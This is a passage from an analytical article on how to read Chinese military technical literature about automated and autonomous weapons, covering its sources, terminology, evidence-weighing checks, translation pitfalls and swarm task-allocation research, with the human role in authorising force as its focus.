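# Chinese military technical literature on automation and autonomy: what it reveals about doctrine and oversight

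## What is Chinese military technical literature, and what do its main terms mean?

Chinese military technical literature is openly published writing in which officers and engineers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and researchers in the Chinese defence industry describe methods for building and using weapons. A typical item is a journal paper on how drones might divide targets among themselves or how a computer might recognise an enemy radar. Analysts abroad read this literature alongside essays on military theory, the PLA's newspaper and officer textbooks, and Chinese government policy papers. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to identify what Chinese defence experts regard as their obstacles.

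Chinese military technical literature contains a great deal about weapons that need less human help, but little about who controls them. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025 for the American research institute RAND. The vast majority of the research concerned better weapons, cooperation between weapons, and the kill chain (杀伤链), the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. They found little on uncontrolled AI agency or the risk of escalation, and could not establish why. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, had already noted that discussion of "meaningful human control", a standard phrase in the international debate, seemed less established in Chinese writing than in American.

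Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, reached a rather different conclusion. They read 52 articles from Chinese newspapers, 69 per cent of them from the PLA's own newspapers, and found that most of the writers wanted humans to keep some control over machines. The two findings can both be right, because newspaper essayists and engineers write for different purposes, and a worry about AI escaping control differs from a rule about who approves a strike. An analyst's findings therefore depend a good deal on which texts they read and which words they search for.

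### Who writes and publishes it

The PLA is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Kania points out that Chinese leaders have long prized centralised command of the military and may hesitate to hand decisions to individual officers, let alone to machines. A Chinese author who insists on "control" may therefore mean the Party's command of the army rather than an operator's power over a weapon.

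Much of the engineering work comes from the PLA's own universities. The National University of Defense Technology has the largest presence in the RAND review. It has a journal under its own name and a laboratory for precision guidance and automatic target recognition. Wang and colleagues reviewed everything the faculty of its College of Intelligence Science had published. The individual services also run engineering universities, including the Air Force Engineering University and the Naval Engineering University, which each have a journal. Four researchers at the Air Force Engineering University wrote about predicting the intent of unmanned systems, so that a defender can tell an attack drone from a reconnaissance drone or a decoy.

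Two other PLA institutions focus more on ideas about war than on algorithms. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's highest-level research institute for military science, and its staff wrote over a quarter of the articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample. The PLA National Defense University trains commanders ranked senior colonel and above, as Joel Wuthnow explains in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021). It is easy to confuse with the National University of Defense Technology and the American National Defense University, where Wuthnow works.

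The defence industry's state-owned conglomerates also have their own research institutes. According to Kania, an institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a missile builder, began work on deep learning for target detection in 2015. In 2016 it organised a competition in AI-based recognition of radar targets, in which companies and universities took part. Civilian universities also contribute. The Beijing Institute of Technology, for example, set up an "intelligent weapons experimental class" with a first intake of 31 students.

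### The kinds of text, and which of them can state doctrine

The engineering work appears in technical journals such as *Acta Armamentarii* (兵工学报), *Modern Defense Technology* (现代防御技术), *Tactical Missile Technology* (战术导弹技术) and *Command Information Systems and Technology* (指挥信息系统与技术). All four are among the 16 journals that Wang and colleagues reviewed. PLA-affiliated bodies publish only some of the 16, so "PLA journal" is a loose label for the group. The others are general AI or defence-industry periodicals, such as *Acta Automatica Sinica*, in which PLA researchers often publish. One example of this literature is a 2025 paper in *Acta Armamentarii* with the English title "UAV Ground Attack Mission Assignment Method Based on Damage Assessment Results". The paper is about deciding which drone (unmanned aerial vehicle, or UAV) should attack which target on the ground.

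Theory journals discuss how war is changing and how the PLA should respond. Foreign analysts cite *China Military Science* (中国军事科学) most readily. In 2016 it printed a summary of a workshop on the match in which AlphaGo, a Google program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The participants discussed what the result meant for military command. Kania cites that summary when she considers whether the PLA will keep people involved in decisions to use force.

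*PLA Daily* (解放军报), the official newspaper of the armed forces, prints essays on military theory as well as news. In the months that the RAND team covered, one or two essays a month dealt with AI and the kill chain. Their writers ranged from staff of the Academy of Military Sciences to members of an air-defence brigade. One essay, available in English as *PLA Daily Translation: Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, appeared on 21 January 2025 on page 7, in the Military Forum section. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The essay belonged to a column on future warfare that had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. Most of the open argument about humans and machines takes place in such essays, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the views in them may not be official policy.

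Textbooks carry more authority. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), which two institutions publish in separate versions. The Academy of Military Sciences issued editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013, and the PLA National Defense University issued its own in 1999 and 2015, with revisions in 2017 and 2020. Scholars disagree about how much weight the books carry. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls the 2020 revision a "decisive doctrinal turn". Wuthnow describes the series as doctrinal teaching material rather than doctrine as such, though he thinks its authors could probably consult classified documents. Wuthnow's reading is safer, because the textbooks show officers how their teachers think about war but do not give orders to units.

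Government papers state policy to the public and other countries. Examples are the 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, and the position paper on autonomous weapons that China submitted to a United Nations expert group in 2018. These papers bind the government only politically, if at all, and contain no tactical detail such as how a battery commander should fight.

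Doctrine in the strict sense means the authorised principles by which a military intends to fight. As Finkelstein (2021) explains in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, the PLA has no single word for it. The nearest terms are "operations regulations" (作战条令), "operational methods" (作战方法, or 战法 for short) and "operations laws" (作战法规). The highest-level documents are called *gangyao* (纲要), translated as "guidelines" or "outline". They give authoritative guidance that officers are supposed to study and carry out.

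In November 2020 the Central Military Commission issued the *Guidelines on Joint Operations of the Chinese People's Liberation Army (Trial)*, the PLA's first new joint doctrine in 20 years. "Joint" means that the army, navy, air force and other forces fight together. State media covered the issuance widely but left out the contents. Finkelstein read 37 articles on the Guidelines and found that most repeated the same official wording. The document itself was not public as of 2021, and he did not expect it to be released. The American counterpart, *Joint Publication 3-0*, is free to download. Breaking Defense, an American news site, reports that no military *gangyao* is public, although Chinese military journals discuss them. China's formal military strategy, the military strategic guidelines (军事战略方针), has also gone unpublished in recent years.

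Outsiders therefore cannot read most of the texts that could settle what the PLA's doctrine on human control is. Other texts are evidence of varying quality about that doctrine.

### Unmanned, automated, autonomous, intelligentised

Chinese authors use four words for weapons that do more with less human help, and English summaries tend to blur them.

"Unmanned" (无人) literally means "without a person". The term indicates that nobody is aboard, but not who or what makes the decisions. A remote pilot or software may steer an unmanned aircraft for the whole flight, and some aircraft allow either. Kania stresses that nobody can tell whether a pilot or software is in control by looking at the machine.

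Automation (自动化) means that a machine carries out a fixed procedure when something triggers it. A drone that flies home along a stored route whenever it loses its radio link is automated. Autonomy (自主) is a machine's ability to choose its own actions towards a goal in conditions that nobody fully specified in advance. A drone that meets an unexpected radar, works out a new route around it and then picks a different target has a fair amount of autonomy. The difference is one of degree, and it does not depend on whether the machine uses AI, since a designer can achieve autonomy without machine learning.

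Intelligentisation (智能化) is the broadest and most political term. Xi has described the modernisation of the PLA as a sequence of mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. According to Wang and colleagues, mechanisation supplies modern weapons in large numbers, informatisation connects them and extracts their data, and intelligentisation uses AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. The term also covers warehouses, vehicle maintenance and officer training. Pollpeter and Kerrigan distinguish it from "intelligent warfare" (智能化战争), the narrower idea of how AI will be used in combat, but they add that Chinese writers often mix the two and have not agreed on a definition of intelligent warfare.

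An "intelligentised" weapon may have only modest automation. The designer of the GJ-1, an armed drone of the PLA Air Force, called it "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself when it meets unexpected conditions, which is far short of choosing whom to attack. At the other extreme, the PLA's official 2011 dictionary defined an "AI weapon" (人工智能武器) as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

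Kania observes that Chinese strategists and scientists write of "AI weapons" or "intelligentised weapons" more often than of "autonomous weapons" (自主武器), a term more common in Chinese writing about the international debate on banning such weapons. Someone who searches for "autonomous weapons" will therefore find a disproportionate number of texts about diplomacy and ethics and miss many about the weapons themselves. Searching for "intelligentised" instead helps only in part, because the official English version of the 2019 white paper generally uses "intelligent", and many engineering papers use neither term in their titles. For example, the Chinese title of the *Acta Armamentarii* paper on ground attack uses only the ordinary word for drone, 无人机.

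Even a text that uses the word for "autonomous" can leave unclear whether an officer approves a strike before anyone fires. Two authors from an air-defence brigade of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, wrote in *PLA Daily* in January 2025 about a system that assigns strikes much as a taxi app assigns rides. In the passage that Wang and colleagues translate, the software is a "decision-support system" (辅助决策系统), which suggests that a person decides, but the same sentence describes it as "autonomously assigning strike tasks" and "autonomously closing the kill chain".

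### Human control, oversight and the loop

Human control is a person's power to authorise, change or stop a weapon's use of force, and the knowledge and time to use that power. Oversight is the rules, tests, reviews and lines of responsibility by which an institution governs its weapons and the people who use them. Either can exist without the other. A missile may pass every test and legal review and still be impossible to recall after launch. A drone pilot may have a working abort switch even though the army never properly tested the drone's software.

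The distinction helps in reading Chinese sources. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that AI models cannot take responsibility for actions, so their users must set up clear mechanisms of accountability. His argument concerns oversight, and we cannot infer from it whether anyone could stop a particular weapon. The main American instrument of oversight is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which regulates how the US military develops and uses autonomous functions in weapons. Kania knew of no Chinese parallel in 2020, and the PLA had published nothing on how it tests such systems. The PLA does test weapons at several purpose-built bases, but outsiders do not know the rules it follows.

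Military writers in both countries describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a person or machine observes, decides and acts. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had been testing swarm software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. The drones fly in formation and divide up tasks such as reconnaissance. Suppose they also carried weapons and found a column of vehicles.

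- With a human in the loop, each drone that is ready to strike sends a request and holds its fire until the operator approves. If 200 requests arrive over ten minutes, the operator has three seconds for each.
- With a human on the loop, the drones go ahead with their strikes while the operator watches and can call them off. An operator who is looking at the wrong screen has in effect consented.
- With the human out of the loop, the operator starts the mission and nobody takes part after that.

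These positions apply to individual tasks, so the same drone can navigate with nobody in the loop but need approval to fire. They can also change during a mission. If jamming cuts the radio link, an operator who was on the loop is now out of the loop, unless the designers made the drone hold fire when it loses contact.

Governments also differ on whether a weapon under human supervision counts as an "autonomous weapon". The American directive, as Kania reports it, applies the term to any weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input, expressly including weapons that a supervisor can override. In a 2018 paper to the United Nations, which she also cites, China called a weapon autonomous only if no person intervenes in its task or controls it at any stage. A swarm with a human on the loop would therefore be autonomous under the American definition but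 not under the Chinese one.

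## How much weight can a Chinese defence article bear as evidence?

The PLA publishes almost none of its doctrine, so foreign analysts have to work from articles by individual officers and engineers, and can easily give one article too much weight. In early 2024 the *New York Times* reported a possible "major shift" in China's nuclear doctrine, based partly on two sentences about strategic deterrence by a PLA author, Chen Jiaqi. Kulacki (2024), in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, found that Chen, at the time of writing, worked with graduate students in a school that had once been the PLA's logistics institute. Chen's article ran to two pages in a bimonthly magazine, between a piece on humidity monitoring in ordnance stores and one on equipment security. Its keywords did not include nuclear weapons. In the same paragraph as the quoted sentences, Chen mentioned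 "nuclear weapons and other traditional strategic deterrent weapons", so Chen was not using "strategic deterrent" simply as a euphemism for nuclear weapons.

Kulacki has a stake in the argument because he works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that fears an American nuclear build-up. But anyone with the magazine and a database login can check these facts. Similar checks work for articles on AI and autonomy.

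### Seven checks

1. Identify the author's unit, job and rank. This rules out mistaking a bystander for an insider. Bylines often give the unit. Jiang and Zhao (2025), in *基于订单的空天防御杀伤链作战效能评估*, a paper on air and space defence, both list the PLA National Defense University, and Jiang adds the PLA's Unit 71352 in Zhangjiakou. Sometimes an e-mail address gives the employer away. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods of choosing targets for joint operations, and Zheng's address ends in cetc.com.cn, the domain of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence firm. Rank alone can mislead. Sun (2026), who wrote about the military uses of AI, is a major general and once headed an institute at the Academy of Military Sciences. But Sun's year of birth is 1936, and the article is better evidence of a veteran's views than of current planning.

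2. Look up who runs the periodical. Chinese mastheads name a supervising body (主管单位) and a sponsor (主办单位). In the Chinese Association of Automation's *中国自动化学会通讯* (2025), a newsletter, these are the China Association for Science and Technology and the automation association itself, both civilian. The editors add a notice that each article reflects only its author's views. This check rules out calling something a PLA publication because an officer wrote in it. A military sponsor does not turn opinion into policy either. On one page of its Military Forum, PLA Daily (2020) ran a heading that means "contending views" (观点争鸣) and an essay warning that human supervision of AI in war might weaken badly or disappear.

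3. Read the funding note (基金项目), if there is one. Lü, Yu and Dong (2025), in *飞行器集群协同制导新进展*, reviewed ways for swarms of aircraft to guide themselves together. Their note begins with the National Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funder of basic research. The check therefore rules out assuming a military customer because the subject sounds military. A grant from a weapons programme would be better evidence of official interest in the problem, though not that anyone adopted the solution.

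4. Work out who the intended readers were. An engineer writing for other engineers leaves out what they all know, and that may include who presses the button. Newspaper essayists address officers across the PLA, and Wang and colleagues expect them to keep closer to the Party's positions and to pass over awkward weaknesses. This check rules out reading an engineer's omission as a policy, or an essayist's confidence as a test result.

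5. Check whose weapons the text describes. Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch #1*, summarise a paper by naval researchers on how to stop microwave weapons and air-defence missiles from getting in each other's way. The title contains the word "foreign" (国外), and the cases include the American Phalanx gun and Standard-2 missile. The paper cannot show that Chinese ships carry such a combination. It does suggest that Chinese naval researchers think the problem is worth solving.

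6. Separate hardware from simulation and opinion. This rules out treating a proposal as a capability. Ye, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *面向饱和攻击防空预警的组网雷达异质任务协同调度架构*, report that their software can share out work among radars during a mass drone attack, but they tested it only in simulation. Patents need the same caution. Wang and colleagues discuss the Air Force Engineering University's work on predicting the intent of unmanned systems as an "article". Their own reference list shows a Chinese patent from 2022, which covers aerial targets in general. An inventor can patent a method that no unit has ever used.

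7. Look for independent repetition. This rules out one author's hobby-horse. Chinese news sites often reprint PLA Daily essays, so three web pages may amount to one source. Repetition is worth most when it comes from a different kind of evidence, such as a purchase or an exercise, or from a more authoritative text. Burke, Gunness and colleagues, in *People’s Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, argue that, since the PLA has not fought recently, the best guide to how it would fight is the set of operational concepts it develops under the Party's strategic guidelines. An idea that turns up there deserves far more weight than one that turns up in ten essays.

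Which check matters most depends on the claim. The sixth matters most for a claim that the PLA *has* something. The author's position and the status of the text matter more for a claim that the PLA *permits* something, such as a machine firing without approval, because even a working prototype is not evidence of the rules for its use.

### Secrecy, careers and American examples

Chinese technical journals commonly ask authors for a certificate from their employer that the manuscript contains no secrets. The published record has therefore been screened at least once, and the screening probably removes some subjects more than others. A paper on who may authorise the launch of a named missile, and what happens when the radio link fails, would reveal far more than a general algorithm for matching missiles to targets.

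A colleague of Kulacki from China's nuclear weapons laboratory said, "People who know don't publish, and people who publish don't know." That is too strong for engineering, where the National University of Defense Technology publishes plenty of work by people who evidently know their subject, but it may be about right for command procedures. An analyst who finds nothing in print about launch authority cannot tell whether the PLA has no rules on it or has rules that it does not allow to be published.

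On 9 February 2025 the Chinese authorities announced tighter controls on spreading military information online, which took effect on 1 March. Morris and Gao expect them to curb the images, maps and details of troop movements that internet users and military bloggers post. That would leave outsiders with less material to check a journal article against, though the measures do not change how journals review manuscripts.

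What gets published also depends on why people write. A graduate student may need a paper to finish a degree, and an engineer may want the next grant. Both have reason to present a method as new and faster than the old one, and adding a step in which an officer confirms the target would usually make the reported results worse. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, CSET's study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, describes a related incentive. The writers it studied tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections, and often cited the gap as a reason for China to spend more on research. CSET had chosen working-level writers partly because critics can dismiss leaders' public statements as "cheap talk". That was a sensible choice, but writers who want funding also have an incentive to slant their claims.

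Chinese military articles use American examples for several purposes. A 2021 PLA Daily essay on precision strike supports a general forecast by citing the American hunt for Osama bin Laden as evidence that big-data analysis can find a person. *多模式融合的武器目标分配系统模型设计*, a paper on assigning air-defence weapons to targets, borrows a design framework from the US Department of Defense but proposes its own system. Writing about a foreign system can also let an author discuss a Chinese problem safely, without revealing anything about Chinese equipment or embarrassing a superior. Readers often cannot tell when an author is doing this. A passage about an American weapon should therefore count as evidence of what interests Chinese authors, and as evidence of what China is building only if other sources support it.

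### Translation traps

The word 订单 is central to several of these papers. It means a customer's order, as for a taxi or a takeaway meal, whereas a military order is 命令. He, Qi and colleagues (2025) say in *一种订单式雷达情报保障新模式* that they took their idea from ride-hailing, with a unit requesting radar information much as a passenger requests a car. Related terms are 派单, when the platform assigns a job to a driver, and 抢单, when drivers compete for it. The published English title of the paper by Jiang and Zhao ends in "Kill Chain Based on Order". Someone reading only the English could easily think that a commander gives the order, which would be a serious mistake in a study of human control.

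The Chinese word for "autonomous", 自主, can also mean "home-grown", as in 自主创新, usually translated as "indigenous innovation". The common phrase 自主可控, literally "autonomous and controllable", usually describes chips or software that China can make without relying on foreign suppliers, so a search for texts that combine autonomy with control will return articles about supply chains. "Control" (控制) is also ambiguous, because in engineering papers it mostly refers to technical tasks such as keeping a drone in formation.

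Chinese verbs have no tense. A writer can describe what a system does, will do or ought to do in the same words, and the translator has to choose which meaning to give in English.

### The essay by Gao and Chen

Gao Kai and Chen Liang, the two air-defence authors who compared the assignment of strikes to a taxi app, published their essay in PLA Daily on 23 January 2025. Wang and colleagues translate its title as "'Order Assignment': A New Mode of Precision Strike". In the key passage, a target list goes out in real time, and a decision-support system compares the available weapons and the damage each would probably do. Nobody fixes in advance which weapon will strike. The strikes are then assigned, firepower from several domains is linked up, and the kill chain is closed. Gao and Chen call the first and last of these three steps "autonomous" (自主).

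This article reads like doctrine because it appeared in the Central Military Commission's newspaper and its authors serve in a frontline command. The title also refers to a "new mode" (新样式) as if it already existed. The Chinese sentence has no "could" or "should" and no tense, so a proposal looks just like a description of current practice.

The seven checks considerably lower the standing of Gao and Chen's essay as evidence. Their unit is a strength, because air defenders have to decide quickly which launcher should take which target, so the two probably know the problem first-hand. But brigades do not issue doctrine for the PLA, and the essay appeared in a column of views on intelligent warfare that was meant to get officers thinking about the subject. In the quoted passage, Gao and Chen name no Chinese system and report no test. When Wang and colleagues looked for signs that the PLA was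 already using AI to speed up the decision loop, they found "only conceptual discussions" and no concrete applications.

The essay's main strength as evidence is that other papers repeat its idea. Jiang and Zhao evaluated an order-based kill chain later in 2025. *面向区域防空场景的杀伤链设计方法 (2025)* describes a regional air-defence kill chain that uses both order-grabbing and order-dispatching, and Ye and colleagues, at three civilian universities, applied order-dispatching to radars. The idea clearly has supporters beyond one brigade. However, these authors may all have got it from the same taxi apps, and none of them shows that the PLA has adopted it.

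Evidence from industry is more solid. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* that the arms maker Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System sent out drones in a recent PLA exercise and used their data to track targets, draw up strike plans and distribute firing information. This makes software of the general type Gao and Chen describe quite plausible, but it does not show that their brigade has it or that the Norinco system fires without approval.

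The Chinese sentence lists six actions but names an actor only for the evaluating, which the decision-support system does. Chinese writers can leave out the subject, so readers have to infer who or what issues the target list, assigns the tasks and closes the chain. In the RAND translation, the software does the last two. That is the natural reading, but the grammar does not require it. Much of the interpretation depends on the adverb 自主, which applies to assigning tasks and closing the chain but not to issuing the target list. Gao and Chen do not say in this passage who puts a target on that list.

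"Closing the kill chain" would ordinarily include firing the weapon, which is why the phrase alarms foreign readers. It could also mean that software passes data from sensor to launcher without a person relaying it, while an officer still approves the strike. Both readings fit the sentence, but the first fits the repeated "autonomously" somewhat better.

The essay shows that in January 2025 two members of a frontline command favoured letting software match weapons to targets, and that the editors of PLA Daily were willing to print the idea with no explicit role for a human in its central sentence. This is useful evidence about military opinion, but it cannot establish that the Eastern Theater Command has such a system, or that PLA rules would let it fire on its own. The same sentence in an official manual would be stronger evidence.

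### Studies of many articles at once

Reading a hundred articles protects an analyst against one eccentric author, but the way the articles are selected can bias the sample. Wang and colleagues built their list of journals by snowballing, which means starting from known sources and adding others that these lead to. This method tends to find more sources like the ones it started with. The 16 journals they selected all contained several AI articles by PLA-affiliated authors. They cover weapons, computing, electronic warfare and control engineering, but none specialises in military law, ethics or command theory, where an author would have more reason to discuss who authorises force.

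The RAND team consider the set representative partly because its contents match the PLA's stated aim of using AI in kill chains. This match is weak evidence, because engineering journals chosen for their military AI papers would show it regardless of what other journals published.

If an analyst drew 100 articles at random and none mentioned human approval of strikes, the analyst could say with some confidence that fewer than about 3 per cent of articles in the whole literature mention it. If the true share were *p*, the chance of finding no such article would be (1 − *p*)^100, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3 per cent. In a literature of 5,000 articles, up to about 150 could still mention it. A snowball sample would not support even this estimate, because the articles left out may differ systematically from those included.

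The next problem is how much of each article the analyst read. Many of the journals do not offer full text online, so Wang and colleagues used a mixture of abstracts, summaries and complete articles. An abstract has room for the method and the main result, so a statement that the commander confirms the target list would probably appear only in the body of the article. Abstracts are therefore good evidence of what a field works on, but a topic's absence from them is poor evidence that the field ignores it.

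Keyword searches, which the RAND team used for the news media, can miss relevant material even in full texts. A search for "human in the loop" (人在回路) misses texts that instead use "the commander confirms" (指挥员确认) or "manual intervention" (人工干预), while a broad term like "control" finds nearly everything. A count of matches means little unless the analyst publishes the search terms and has read enough of the texts to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed.

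A count of articles also gives a student exercise the same weight as a paper from a major weapons programme, and it can't easily separate important papers from trivial ones. Scholars often use citations for this, but articles from 2024 and 2025 had not had time to collect many when the RAND team did its review, and even a much-cited method may never reach a military unit. Funding notes might help to show which projects the military cares about, and Wang and colleagues suggest using them in future work.

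Publication can also lag well behind the research. Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2024, and it came out at the end of August 2025. A survey of recent journals therefore partly describes what researchers were doing a year or more earlier, which matters in a field that moves as fast as AI.

### Access to Chinese databases since 2023

Most of this research depends on the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a commercial database that holds more than 90 per cent of China's scholarly publications, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). On 1 April 2023 CNKI cut off foreign users from part of its collection. The Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) lists theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics as the content whose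 full text became unavailable. Foreign libraries had already lost some journals over copyright.

Accounts differ a little on the reason for the suspension. CNKI's *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* refers to rules on sending data abroad that took effect in September 2022. The librarians cite new requirements from China's internet regulator in March 2023, and Times Higher Education reported an apparent directive from the security services.

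CNKI later reversed much of the cut. East View, one of its foreign distributors, reports in *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2024) that conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks were back by March 2024. Theses were then open for testing in three subject groups: literature, history and philosophy; education and social sciences; and economics and management. That first batch did not include the groups that contain engineering, information technology and military affairs. In April East View listed master's and doctoral theses as available again. Its list of restored content did not include patents.

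Access to Chinese journals in late 2026 is workable but uneven. Anyone can search CNKI for free but has to pay for full text, according to the National Diet Library's *中国の雑誌記事・論文の探し方*, a Japanese guide updated in September 2026. The library offers CNKI's journals and newspapers on its premises and says that no other institution in Japan subscribes to them in every field. Wanfang, another Chinese database, covers more than 8,800 journals and asks readers to register before opening an article.

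These access arrangements can produce a sample that mentions human control less often than the full literature does. A doctoral thesis has space to explain the whole command process, including steps that a six-page paper leaves unstated, so an analyst without theses loses some of the sources most likely to mention a human operator. Because searching is free but reading the full text costs money, researchers are also more likely to rely on abstracts. Anyone who compares articles from before and after April 2023 may mistake a change in access for a change in Chinese thinking.

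Kulacki's careful case against treating Chen Jiaqi's article as a guide to nuclear strategy rested partly on a search of CNKI's overseas edition, which found only one article by Chen on military affairs. That search cannot show that Chen published nothing else, but Chen's job and the magazine's obscurity still support Kulacki's case.

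## What do the technical papers work on, and where would a human appear in them?

The RAND survey that Wang and colleagues published on 4 March 2026 is a convenient catalogue of the engineering work. Its more than 100 items include news and commentary, so the number of technical papers is lower, and the team read some of those papers only as abstracts. The survey period starts in January 2024, where earlier RAND research stopped, but the team did not keep strictly to its chosen dates and 16 chosen journals. The reference list includes a 2019 article on military data governance, a 2021 article on drone formations, and papers from two PLA university journals outside the 16. These exceptions do little harm to a catalogue, but they would matter to anyone calculating percentages from it.

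Wang and colleagues sort the weapons research into four areas:

- AI at the separate steps of the kill chain
- combining information from land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum
- cooperation among many machines
- sending and processing data

Papers on logistics, such as one on calculating aircraft fuel with a neural network, are far fewer.

Some of the survey's in-text citations lead to the wrong paper, so the titles in the reference list are a safer guide. The citation for recognising what an enemy radar is doing leads to a paper on identifying interference, and the paper on radar modes is cited for a remark about groups of targets.

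Many of these papers have no obvious place for a human decision about force. The catalogue includes a design for a network switch and a model for predicting how many container trucks will arrive at a port, and readers would not expect to find a discussion of launch authority in either.

### Along the kill chain

*Small Target Detection Algorithm for UAVs Based on Multi-Scale Attention Mechanism* is a typical title for the finding step. A detector of this kind draws a box around something in a drone's picture and attaches a confidence score. People label the pictures used to train it and decide how high the score must be before the box counts as a target. Engineers treat this threshold as one of many settings, although it can matter a great deal to a person inside the box.

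*Intelligent Airborne Radar Operating Mode Recognition Algorithm Based on PDW Reconstruction* describes software that classifies what an aircraft's radar is doing, such as searching the sky or tracking one target. The software infers this from pulse descriptor words (PDWs), which record each radar pulse's frequency, length and timing. An officer may read the resulting label, or the label may go straight to another program.

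*Infrared Ship Target Tracking Based on Saliency-Guided Siamese Network* is about following a ship through a series of infrared images. Trackers of this type need a first image in which a person or a detector has already marked the ship.

The step that Wang and colleagues call "target" consists mostly of guidance. *Guidance Law with Impact Angle and Field-of-View Constraints*, for example, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to steer a weapon so that it hits at a chosen angle without losing sight of its target. Somebody or something has already fired the weapon by then, so a guidance paper is the wrong place to look for the decision to fire.

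The RAND team's only example of work on predicting an enemy's intent is the 2022 patent from the Air Force Engineering University. *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information*, from 2024, divides a fight between drone swarms into situation assessment, inference of intent, task planning and manoeuvre decisions. These stages follow the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an American model of decision-making in combat. There is no separate stage for approval. An officer might approve an attack during task planning, or the swarm might infer what the enemy drones intend and attack them without anyone's consent.

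Humans appear most clearly in the papers on support for commanders. The title *Intelligent Auxiliary Analysis Method for Combat Area Selection Oriented to Command Levels and Tasks* implies a user, since "auxiliary" (辅助) software has to assist someone. *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* also implies one, because a prediction only needs to be interpretable if a person will read it. According to Wang and colleagues, some of this research looks at how to arrange the computer's options so that officers can choose among them more easily.

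However, the RAND team's heading for this group, "decision support for command and control", also covers a paper on autonomous manoeuvre decisions for drones in air combat, where software replaces a pilot's judgement. A reader who sees only the heading could easily assume that every paper in the group involves a human decision-maker.

### Swarms and their radio links

Swarm researchers study how drones can avoid collisions, hold a formation, surround an intruder and divide targets among themselves. *Multi-UAV Cooperative Encirclement Method Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, describes drones that learn to surround a target together. From the range of missions in such papers, the RAND team infer that the PLA expects swarms to fight other swarms, and that this requires systems "capable of complex coordination without continuous human oversight". A swarm that attacks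 without supervision would fit that description even if an officer had authorised the attack by approving a list of targets beforehand.

Whether an officer could check a swarm's plan depends partly on where the software computes it. *Review on UAV swarm task allocation technology* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares centralised methods, in which a control centre works out every drone's assignment, with distributed methods, in which the drones negotiate or react to what each one senses. Centralised calculation can put a heavy load on the control centre. Negotiation is easier to extend to more drones but needs good communications. Reactive methods are simple, robust and little affected by the size of the swarm.

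A centralised method can produce a complete plan before any drone acts, which an officer could then inspect and reject. With reactive drones, the plan takes shape only as they fly, so an officer would have to set limits beforehand or monitor each drone individually. But the "control centre" (控制中心) in such papers may be just a computer with no person involved, perhaps aboard one of the aircraft.

An officer who wants to stop a drone in flight usually needs a radio link to it. In *一种基于狼群算法的集群通信自组织拓扑方法*, a paper on self-organising networks for swarms, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine the drones' positions and the state of their communications equipment into a measure they call "equivalent distance" (等效距离). Their software keeps searching for the shortest path through the network by that measure. They tested the method in simulation and on physical equipment, and a national laboratory for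 secure communications partly funded the work. They say the method is meant to let the drones coordinate reliably. The same network could carry an order to stop if it also reaches an operator.

Some researchers keep a crewed aircraft in the group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) review such teams in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* and grade their coordination in physical, informational, cognitive and social terms. These systems include a pilot by definition, but the pilot does not necessarily approve each shot.

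### How a task-assignment model works

In swarm research, a decision about force ought to be easiest to find in work on dividing targets among weapons. In *基于MR-WPA的无人机蜂群多目标打击任务分配* (*Modern Defense Technology*, 2025), Fei, Zhao and colleagues score each possible plan for a swarm that has to strike several targets. The score measures strike effectiveness, using the targets' distance, threat and value, and software then looks for the highest-scoring plan. An officer's permission is not one of the three factors, although an officer might have supplied the values. All five authors are at a school for non-commissioned officers of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, so the paper is weak evidence about any particular weapons programme.

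The number of possible plans grows very fast. If each of 20 drones can go to any of 10 targets, there are 10^20 plans, far too many to check one at a time. Fei and colleagues therefore use a "wolf pack algorithm", a search method loosely modelled on hunting wolves. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Task Allocation Strategy of the UAV Swarm*, set out a version of it step by step:

1. The software creates a set of complete plans, 100 in their main settings. Each plan is a "wolf", and the best one is the leader.
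2. Some wolves try small changes to their own plans and keep any change that raises the score.
3. Others copy parts of the leader's plan. A wolf that overtakes the leader becomes the new leader.
4. The remaining wolves either vary their plans or move towards better ones, and the software reworks the weakest.
5. The whole cycle repeats several hundred times, and the best plan at the end is the answer.

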